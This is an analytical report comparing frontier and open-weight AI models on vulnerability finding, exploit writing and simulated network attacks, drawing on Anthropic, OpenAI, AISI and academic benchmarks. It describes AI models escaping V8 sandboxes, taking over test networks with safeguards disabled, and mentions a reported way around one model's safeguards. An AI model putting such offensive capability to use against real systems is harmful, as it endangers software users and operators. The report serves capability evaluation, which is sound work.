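# Why frontier AI models lead on cyber tasks: separating scale, design and resources

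## What could make one AI system better at cyber tasks than another?

Large language models can search software for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an outsider crash a program, read its data or take it over. Some can also write exploits, the working attacks that use such flaws. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, do this better than cheaper models, and people disagree about why. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged too capable at security work for general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credited the model, saying that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for security and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Within two days Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security firm AISLE,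 replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He had shown small, freely downloadable models the relevant pieces of code, and they had recovered much of Anthropic's published analysis. Anthropic sells models and AISLE sells a system, so each company credits its own product. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who works for neither company, wrote with David Lie in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that it was unclear how much of an advance the new models represent.

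### What a deployed system consists of

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it needs other components to audit a program. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates the model, the harness and the playbook. The model reads and reasons about code. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that lets the model open files, run commands, track what it has seen and try again. The playbook is the written audit procedure, which covers where to look first, when to move from finding possible flaws to proving them, and what evidence a report needs. A working system also has an inference budget (the tokens, turns, time or money it may use on a task), tools that check its claims, and people who decide what to do with the results.

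Anthropic's own set-up has all of these parts. Carlini and colleagues place the target program and its source code in an isolated container and start Mythos Preview inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The playbook is one paragraph that essentially asks the model to find a vulnerability. Before the search begins, the model ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Many copies then work in parallel on different files, starting with the most promising, and a final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and worth attention. AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors as a program runs, separates real crashes from imagined ones. Professional triagers check the most severe findings by hand before anyone contacts the software's maintainers. The search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.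 The single run that found its best-known bug cost under $50, though Carlini and colleagues concede that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

"The model found the bug" is therefore shorthand for a result that the model and its scaffold produced together. Fort argues in a later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, that what looks like intuition about where to look is, by Anthropic's own description, a ranking step and many parallel runs. That is fair, but it proves less than he wants. Anthropic had used the same simple scaffold in its earlier bug-finding exercises, so the scaffold alone cannot explain whatever changed when Anthropic switched to the new model.

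### Scale, design and resources

Two such systems can differ in scale, design or resources. Scale means the model's parameters, training data and training compute. Design means the choices people make at a given scale, and consists of model design (the architecture and training recipe) and system design (the harness and playbook). Resources are what someone uses when the system runs, namely tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes, by which providers bill), repeated runs, money, expert time and checking tools.

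Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few, so its active parameter count is smaller than its total. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much computation each token takes. A model can have more total parameters than another but fewer active ones. Among the models that Wang and colleagues use, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has more total parameters than the dense Qwen3.6-27B (35 billion versus 27 billion) but only a ninth as many active ones (3 billion versus 27 billion).

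The difference between total and active parameters matters in this dispute. Fort's headline figure is 3.6 billion active parameters, but that model has 20 billion in total, and his set of "small, cheap" models also includes DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion in total and 37 billion active. Comparing these with frontier models is even harder because laboratories often don't publish parameter counts. Wang and colleagues give both counts for GLM-5.1 (744 billion total, 40 billion active), an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, but can give neither for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The term "frontier" refers to a model's ability, not necessarily its size.

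Training happens in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker or judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Programming suits this well because a computer can often check the answer. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one.

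Scale, design and resources are hard to separate. A laboratory with more money can train a bigger model, but it can also run more experiments on its training recipe and do more reinforcement learning, and these changes tend to arrive in the same release. The "general improvements" that Carlini and colleagues cite could come from more parameters, better data, longer reinforcement learning, or any mixture of these. Distillation makes the separation harder still, since a small distilled model gets part of its skill from someone else's large one.

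The harness overlaps with resources in much the same way. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, use DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs. DeepSec first picks out candidate files by pattern matching. An agent, meaning a model acting in a loop with tools, then investigates them, and a separate session re-examines each finding. Both the pattern matching and the re-examination are design choices, but the first saves tokens while the second uses more. If DeepSec outperforms a bare model, the result therefore reflects both the harness and the resources used, and their contributions can't be separated unless the token budgets match. The harness's share may not be fixed either, since Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that the value of added context and tools depends on the model, the harness and the task together.

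AISLE's term "system" also covers changes to the model itself. In his later essay, Fort describes models that his company has both fine-tuned (trained further for the job) and scaffolded. AISLE's marketing page *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that reportedly matched or beat frontier models on security benchmarks. If that result holds up, it is evidence for specialised training, which is part of model design, but it doesn't show whether harnesses help. Fort lists four inputs to AI security work: intelligence per token, tokens per dollar, tokens per second, and the expertise built into the scaffold and the organisation. The list is sensible for a buyer, but its first item combines scale and training recipe, which this report aims to separate.

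### The five stages of vulnerability work

Fort divides the work on a codebase into five stages: scanning, detection, triage, patching and, sometimes, building an exploit. An exercise he takes from the OWASP benchmark, a public collection of simple security tests, shows what each stage involves. A small web program receives text from a user and looks up a name in a database. If a program like this pastes the user's text straight into its database command, a hostile user can write text that the database will run as part of the command. This program puts the word "safe", the user's text and the word "moresafe" in a list, in that order. It deletes the first item and then uses the second of the two that remain, which is "moresafe". The code looks dangerous but is harmless, because the user's text never reaches the database.

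Scanning means choosing which files to examine in a codebase that may hold hundreds of thousands. A file that accepts outside text and queries a database should rank high. Evaluators seldom score this stage alone. Instead, they give the system a whole repository and check whether its final report contains a flaw they already know about. Wang and colleagues do this with 371 public advisories that they kept out of their playbook's training. If the system misses the flaw, the error can come from scanning or any later stage. Galea Curmi and Wilde add that scoring against one chosen target may give no credit for finding a different, real flaw.

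In detection, the system is given the relevant code and must say what, if anything, is wrong with it. The natural score is sensitivity, the share of vulnerable code that the system flags, which evaluators measure on sets of functions with known labels. However, a system can get high sensitivity by flagging everything, including harmless code.

Triage is where that system would come to grief. Here the task is to separate real flaws from false alarms and to judge how serious the real ones are. The right verdict on the example is that nobody can exploit it today, though one careless edit could change that. Specificity, the share of safe code that the system correctly leaves alone, is the matching score. It needs a known set of safe code, and nobody has one for a live codebase, so Galea Curmi and Wilde use a false-report rate instead:

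false-report rate = (FP + U + B) / (TP + FP + U + B)

TP is the number of reports that prove true, FP the number that prove false, U the number that stay unresolved, and B the number for which a proof was blocked. Schneier says the Mythos announcement lacks a figure of this kind. Anthropic published how often its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but that doesn't measure how many false alarms the unfiltered output contained.

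A good patch for the example would send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that safety would no longer depend on the order of a list. Evaluators can test whether a patch removes the flaw and leaves the rest of the program working. AISLE prefers to test whether the maintainers accept the fix, which is harder to automate.

The harmless version has no flaw to exploit. An exploit against a careless one would succeed if it made the database return records it should have withheld. Exploits are scored by running them, but the standard for success varies widely. CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, requires an input that triggers a known flaw in the old version of a program but not in the repaired one, which is well short of a full attack. Anthropic grades crashes on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. According to NIST's *UK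 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench supplies the vulnerability and requires an end-to-end exploit. A high score there therefore doesn't measure how well a model scans for vulnerabilities.

Some of the disagreement between Anthropic and AISLE disappears when finding flaws is separated from writing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Fort's later essay claims parity with Mythos at finding flaws but explicitly makes no such claim about writing exploits, so both could be right.

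### Attacks on simulated networks

Other tests start from a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses. A model starts from an initial foothold and must work through the network step by step. It is scored on how far it gets or whether it reaches the goal. A model that is good at reading source code may still lose its way over hundreds of steps.

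AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest range, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, and had to do original security research to succeed. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve the results. Its reasons for caution included the absence of human defenders and a network misconfiguration that gave the models a better starting position than intended. A range score, like an audit score, therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget together.

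### Why the answer matters

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back to give defenders a head start, but its *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such capabilities would soon spread. How soon depends on where they come from. If the advantage comes from scale, restricting access can work until someone else can afford a comparable training run. But if it comes from the playbook, it can spread as quickly as people can share a text file. The two playbooks that Wang and colleagues' agents wrote for themselves are 1,616 and 2,177 lines long and need only minor changes to work with another model.

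Governments have already had to act without knowing the answer. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because there was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A legal guide, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. According to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, the company replied that other public models could find the same flaws, which is close to AISLE's argument. But Anthropic was referring to a few minor, already known flaws, so its reply does not contradict its claims about hard ones. It had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove (2026).

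Defenders have to decide which models to pay for. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, while the cheapest model in Fort's test costs $0.11 per million. Fort concludes that a security team should run cheap models over everything and put its effort into the system around them. This is good advice if cheap models find the same flaws as expensive ones given enough attempts, and if someone has the resources to sort out the false alarms. If cheap models can't find those flaws, the money spent on repeated attempts is wasted.

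Downloadable (open-weight) models have recently been only a short way behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model is about level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. One AISI comparison found a gap of 5 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. AISI warns that this result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps as the more recent Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

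## How large is the frontier models' advantage, and on which tasks?

The frontier models' advantage is modest on some tasks and almost total on others. In tests from the spring of 2026, nearly every model could write an input that reached a known flaw in a program, and all of them could sometimes crash the program that way. Very few could then take control of the program. In attacks on simulated networks, the best models' lead also grows as the attack gets longer. The companies that build the models ran many of these tests themselves, so it matters who ran each one.

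### From a crash to a working exploit

Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. In several hundred attempts to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages, it succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise with the newer Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another 29 attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers but did not produce a working exploit.

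This is good evidence that finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws itself, so not knowing where to look can't explain its failures. But the ratio of 181 to 2 is only a rough measure of the gap. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so we can't calculate its success rate. *Firefox 147*, a web page describing the benchmark, lists 50 categories of crash as the starting material, so many of the 181 successes must have begun from similar crashes rather than from 181 different flaws. The engine also ran without the process sandbox that confines it in the real browser, so an attacker would have needed a further exploit to escape that sandbox.

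In Anthropic's second test, the model must also find the flaws. Carlini and colleagues regularly run their models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers grade the worst crash it can cause on Anthropic's five-tier scale, where tier 5 is full control. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

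At the bottom of this ladder, Mythos Preview did a little more than twice as well as the older models, and at the top it had ten successes while they had none. But ten successes in 7,000 runs is only one in 700, and with a single run per entry point, it is impossible to know whether Opus 4.6 would have succeeded once or twice with more attempts.

Anthropic has also tested its models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues took 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since the start of 2026, after the models' training data ended. They gave each model eight attempts to find the flaw in each contract and steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, mainly because it was the only model to exploit all 12. One contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh several that hold little,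 so the 75% gap doesn't show how much more skilled Mythos Preview is.

### Nine models in the same harness

All of these tests compare Anthropic's models with each other, and Anthropic ran them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) comes from designers outside Anthropic and covers nine models from six companies. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives the vulnerable version, a short description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it, so it has little left to find and its task is to build an exploit. Lee and Brumley record how far it gets on a list of 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers.

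Ordinary software checks each capability, with no AI judge. For example, to show that it can read off-limits memory, an exploit has to return a random number that the checker has just put there, then do it again in fresh runs. The flaws are public, and some models may have seen write-ups of them in training, but copying a memory address from a write-up wouldn't work because the address changes every time. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none got credit. A model could still remember a general technique from its training data, as a human expert would.

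Each model gets three attempts per flaw, and its best result counts. Each attempt allows 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. Every model works in the same simple harness with the same six tools. In a "nudged" version, the harness also prompts the model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to wrap up when three-quarters of its turns are gone, and to carry on if it stops early.

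V8 has its own sandbox, meant to keep a flaw in the engine from giving an attacker access to the rest of the program's memory. Lee and Brumley left it on, as it is in Chrome. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage without nudges.

| Model | Triggers the flaw | Gains some control inside the sandbox | Gets outside the sandbox | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
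| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 triggered almost three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview but escaped the sandbox on only a tenth as many. Most of the other models never escaped it. The weaker models made most of their progress on one family of flaws, in the part of V8 that handles WebAssembly (a compact format for running compiled code in a browser), while Mythos Preview's 18 successes came from several families.

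Other accounts of ExploitBench give different totals. Cheng and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with running its own code (arbitrary code execution) on 21 flaws, not 18. They combine the baseline runs with the nudged runs, where it succeeded on 16 flaws, so their total reflects six attempts per flaw instead of three.

GPT-5.5 is the only other model that got this far, and only in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness. Lee and Brumley's paper, dated 15 May, records one success. The public leaderboard as of 18 May, given in a security blog's post also called *ExploitBench* (2026), lists two. Cheng and colleagues also report two, so the leaderboard probably includes a later run. A page from Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, also gives two but says GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox about half the time. The paper doesn't support that claim, because GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox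 on at most two flaws in any version of the test. Bugcrowd may have confused this with gaining some control *inside* the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 did on 22 of 41 flaws when given nudges.

ExploitBench also gives a first indication of how much the harness matters. Codex CLI raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 20, and cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10. Nudging raised the number to 22. The same nudges lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because its runs crashed more often, and slightly reduced Mythos Preview's successes at the top level.

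Lee and Brumley conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of harness. Their results support this for the harnesses they tried. The best one gave GPT-5.5 one extra success at the top level, or two by the leaderboard's count, compared with a gap of 18 between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. But they tried a vendor's harness with only one model, and that harness, Codex CLI, is a general coding tool. They didn't test a system built by specialists for security work, which AISLE says makes the difference.

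The models had the same limit of 300 turns, but they didn't use equal resources. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, compared with $30 for Opus 4.7 and less than a dollar for Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7. Some of this difference comes from the price per token, but a model can also write more in each turn or use more turns. Lee and Brumley reasonably argue that the weaker models weren't short of turns, because their failed runs didn't cluster at the limit. Their other argument, that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, doesn't fit their description of Mythos Preview's successful runs, which typically reached control of memory inside the sandbox by turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200.

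The paper also says that Anthropic's larger models perform better, although Anthropic doesn't publish model sizes. Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them.

### When each model uses its own vendor's harness

The gap between the two leading models looks much smaller on a second academic benchmark. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have. To prove that the exploit works, the model must retrieve a secret that only such code can reach. An AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and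 not an easier one nearby.

The main runs had standard defences switched off. Afterwards the researchers switched the defences on and re-ran the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Harness | Intended flaw | Any flaw | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 65 | 3 |
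| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 157 to 120 on ExploitGym, but the gap nearly disappears if exploits of other flaws also count. On the Linux kernel, which Wang, Schiller and colleagues consider the hardest of the three targets, GPT-5.5 was ahead by 22 to 12. Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, which is nearly true of ExploitGym.

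In V8, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was larger with the defences on (17 to 3) than with them off (38 to 27). GPT-5.5 can often exploit an undefended engine, but it rarely gets past the extra barriers. This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with ExploitBench, where V8's sandbox was on throughout. The kernel is an exception, as GPT-5.5 kept 8 of its successes there with defences on and Mythos Preview kept 3.

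The different harnesses make ExploitGym harder to interpret than ExploitBench. Nobody ran Mythos Preview in Codex CLI or GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, so if one harness manages long sessions better, that advantage looks like the model's. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the test, ran in a competitor's harness, Claude Code.

The models' instructions also differed. Cheng and colleagues write that all the models ran with identical prompts, but the ExploitGym paper reports that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. It doesn't measure how much the file helped, but even a small benefit would matter in a comparison as close as 157 to 120.

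Models also do different amounts of work in two hours. Going by the paper's averages, GPT-5.5 made more than five model calls a minute, Mythos Preview just under three and GLM-5.1 about two. Longer runs helped only some models. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still achieving new successes well after the second hour.

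Some of the low scores also reflect models giving up or refusing tasks. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit, which may be why Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had arranged for the vendors' filters to be off. Because of these refusals, GLM-5.1's four successes probably understate what its owner could get from it.

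The models' runs weren't all judged in the same way. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, and a single judge, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, assessed those runs. Two judges assessed the other models' runs, and people settled the disagreements. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 exploits, Claude made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw. At that rate, only a few of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistaken, too few to change the ranking.

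None of these problems could plausibly explain the difference between 157 successes and 15, especially since Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 used the same harness. They could explain a good part of the difference between 157 and 120.

### Attacks that take many steps

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test one flaw at a time. AISI tests longer attacks on a range called "The Last Ones", a company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

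AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. The size of its lead over Opus 4.6, the next best model, depends on the measure. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, a lead of about 40%, but Opus 4.6 never took over the network. Both models were still making progress as they approached the token limit, so a larger budget might have changed either result.

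AISI also runs "capture the flag" exercises, self-contained puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones. It failed on another range, which simulates an industrial plant's control systems, because it got stuck in the office-style part of the network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so the result doesn't measure its skill with such equipment.

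These results are more credible than most because AISI doesn't sell models. But "The Last Ones" has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route through it. AISI claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

According to NIST, four publicly released closed models had completed the range by the summer, and the two best did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Mythos Preview's lead in April was partly a matter of timing, because other companies' models caught up within a few months.

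### The newer closed models

The same happened in exploit building. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores are averages that include credit for partial progress. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench*, a score tracker, lists Claude Fable 5 at 78%, and Mythos Preview had about 60% on the May leaderboard. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's table lists Astra at 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3%, Fable 5 at 28.4% and Opus 5 at 22%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in the original paper come to 17.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 seem to have no comparable public scores.

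OpenAI published these figures to launch its own product, tested its own models without their production safeguards, and reported each model's best score at any level of effort, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the academic results. The ExploitGym comparison between Astra and Sol is less likely to be biased than the one with Anthropic's models, because Astra and Sol are both OpenAI models.

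OpenAI had doubts about Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench because the benchmark's 41 flaws have been public for some time and Astra might have learned about them in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On that test, Astra's score fell to 39% and Sol's to 5.5%.

OpenAI describes the new results in terms of arbitrary code execution, so Sol's 5.5% may not be on the same scale as its 78.5%. Astra's drop is easier to interpret, because a perfect score on the old test requires code execution on every flaw. Either Astra had benefited from knowing the old flaws or the new ones are harder, and we can't tell which from OpenAI's results. This should lower confidence in high scores on any benchmark of well-known flaws, including Mythos Preview's earlier scores. But the gap between models remains.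 Astra scored seven times as high as Sol on the new flaws, while both were near the top of the scale on the old ones.

The security company Irregular found a similar jump on its FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware with no planted flaws and often require the model to find a new vulnerability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

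### How far behind are the open-weight models?

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap between open and closed models in months. It compares each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that performs about as well. The comparison uses the ranges and a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each narrow task.

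GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model AISI had tested. It performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months that was about the same at every level of difficulty. On the range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. Similarly, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, then five months old, on the narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then seven months old and hadn't been among the best cyber models even when it was new.

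The open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats the range result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the security skill for a particular step or lost track of a long operation. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly smaller than measured.

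A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. Opus 4.6 produced 2 Firefox exploits, while Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, produced 181. An open-weight model that is "four months behind" in June matches the models from before that jump.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, shows how much this matters. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 averaged 34% in Codex CLI on the May leaderboard, which would make the lag about three months. But Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6 and six more than GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in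 one of ten attempts, so the leading closed models are no longer the only ones to do so, though they succeed far more reliably.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench. On FrontierCyber it made progress but solved nothing. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of security than with staying coherent through a long operation, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack. This fits the ExploitBench results, where the weaker models also tended to start and then stall.

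Kimi K3 is a large open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active, many times more than the model behind Fort's headline claim. Kimi K3's results are therefore a poor guide to what the small models in AISLE's test can do.

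## What did small models find when given the vulnerable code?

AISLE's best-known results come from much smaller models than Kimi K3, working on a much narrower task. Fort took two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to present Mythos Preview, cut out the code containing each one, and asked cheap models what was wrong with it. This is a decomposed reproduction, a test that splits a published result into steps and gives another model one of them, with the earlier steps already done. He also tested the models on a third piece of code that looked dangerous but wasn't.

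### The argument for the system

Fort objects that Anthropic presents finding and exploiting flaws as a single ability, which makes it look as if every stage of the work needs a frontier model. In his experience, the stages require very different levels of skill. A model needs only moderate skill to recognise a flaw once it has the right code, but may need much more to invent a new kind of exploit. He argues that most of the value lies in choosing targets, checking findings and earning maintainers' trust, and that a company can build all of that around any competent model. He therefore advises running cheap models over everything.

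AISLE's own record shows that finding old and serious flaws in important software didn't require Mythos Preview. By April 2026 the company had found 15 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including all 12 in a single security release. By its own count, it had found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities across over 30 projects. It did this before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But AISLE used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, and Fort doesn't say which model found what. We therefore can't tell from this record whether small models are good enough, which his tests were meant to show.

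### The FreeBSD flaw

The first flaw had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. It lets an outsider take complete control of a machine that shares files through a service called NFS. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found and exploited it on its own. The flaw is a simple mistake in a function that copies data from an incoming message into a fixed amount of space without checking that the data will fit.

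Fort gave this function to eight models and told them that it handled credentials from the network and that the length of the data came from the incoming message. Each model got one call and no tools. All eight found the overflow, and seven rated it critical. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model with 3.6 billion active parameters. Only DeepSeek R1 calculated the remaining space correctly. The other seven were off by eight bytes, which doesn't change the verdict.

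This shows that recognising a serious flaw in isolated code doesn't always require a frontier model. The French technology site Clubic went further in *Mythos démystifié*, saying that the models had 3 to 5 billion active parameters, but that is true of only two of the eight, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b.

The prompt also helped the small models considerably. The security firm Xint, which has its own product to sell, objects in *You Don't Need Mythos* that Fort tested whether models can recognise a known bug, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files. Fort largely accepts this description, writing in a follow-up post, *System Over Model*, that the small models had been "handed the right snippet of code with leading context".

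Fort then asked seven of the models whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. He credited every model with recognising that two common protections didn't apply, but he had stated this in his prompt, so it is very weak evidence of their ability. He also gave the models the hardest practical problem that Mythos Preview had faced, which was that its attack needed more data than the flaw lets through at once. None of them found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed other ways around the problem, which Fort calls plausible starting points but did not test. The news site The Decoder called these "workable" in *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, though nobody had shown that they worked.

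Fort himself thinks the small models may reach their limit when they have to devise an attack. They can discuss whether a flaw is exploitable, but they didn't invent the step that made Mythos Preview's attack possible. Similarly, the weaker models in ExploitBench often triggered flaws but got no further. Fort expects that tools would narrow the gap, but he didn't give the models any.

### The OpenBSD flaw

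The second flaw, in OpenBSD's networking code, is 27 years old and much harder to see. A model has to notice a missing check and realise that a comparison between two numbers gives the wrong answer when they are very far apart. It then has to work out how these errors make the program try to use a list entry that no longer exists.

Fort called each of the same eight models once and graded their answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, got the A+ for explaining the whole chain and proposing essentially the same fix that OpenBSD adopted. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, got an A− for explaining part of it. Google's Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek R1 identified that the program could end up using a missing entry, but not how an attacker could cause this. R1 considered the problem with the comparison but dismissed it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had rated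 the FreeBSD flaw correctly, failed because it called this code "robust to such scenarios".

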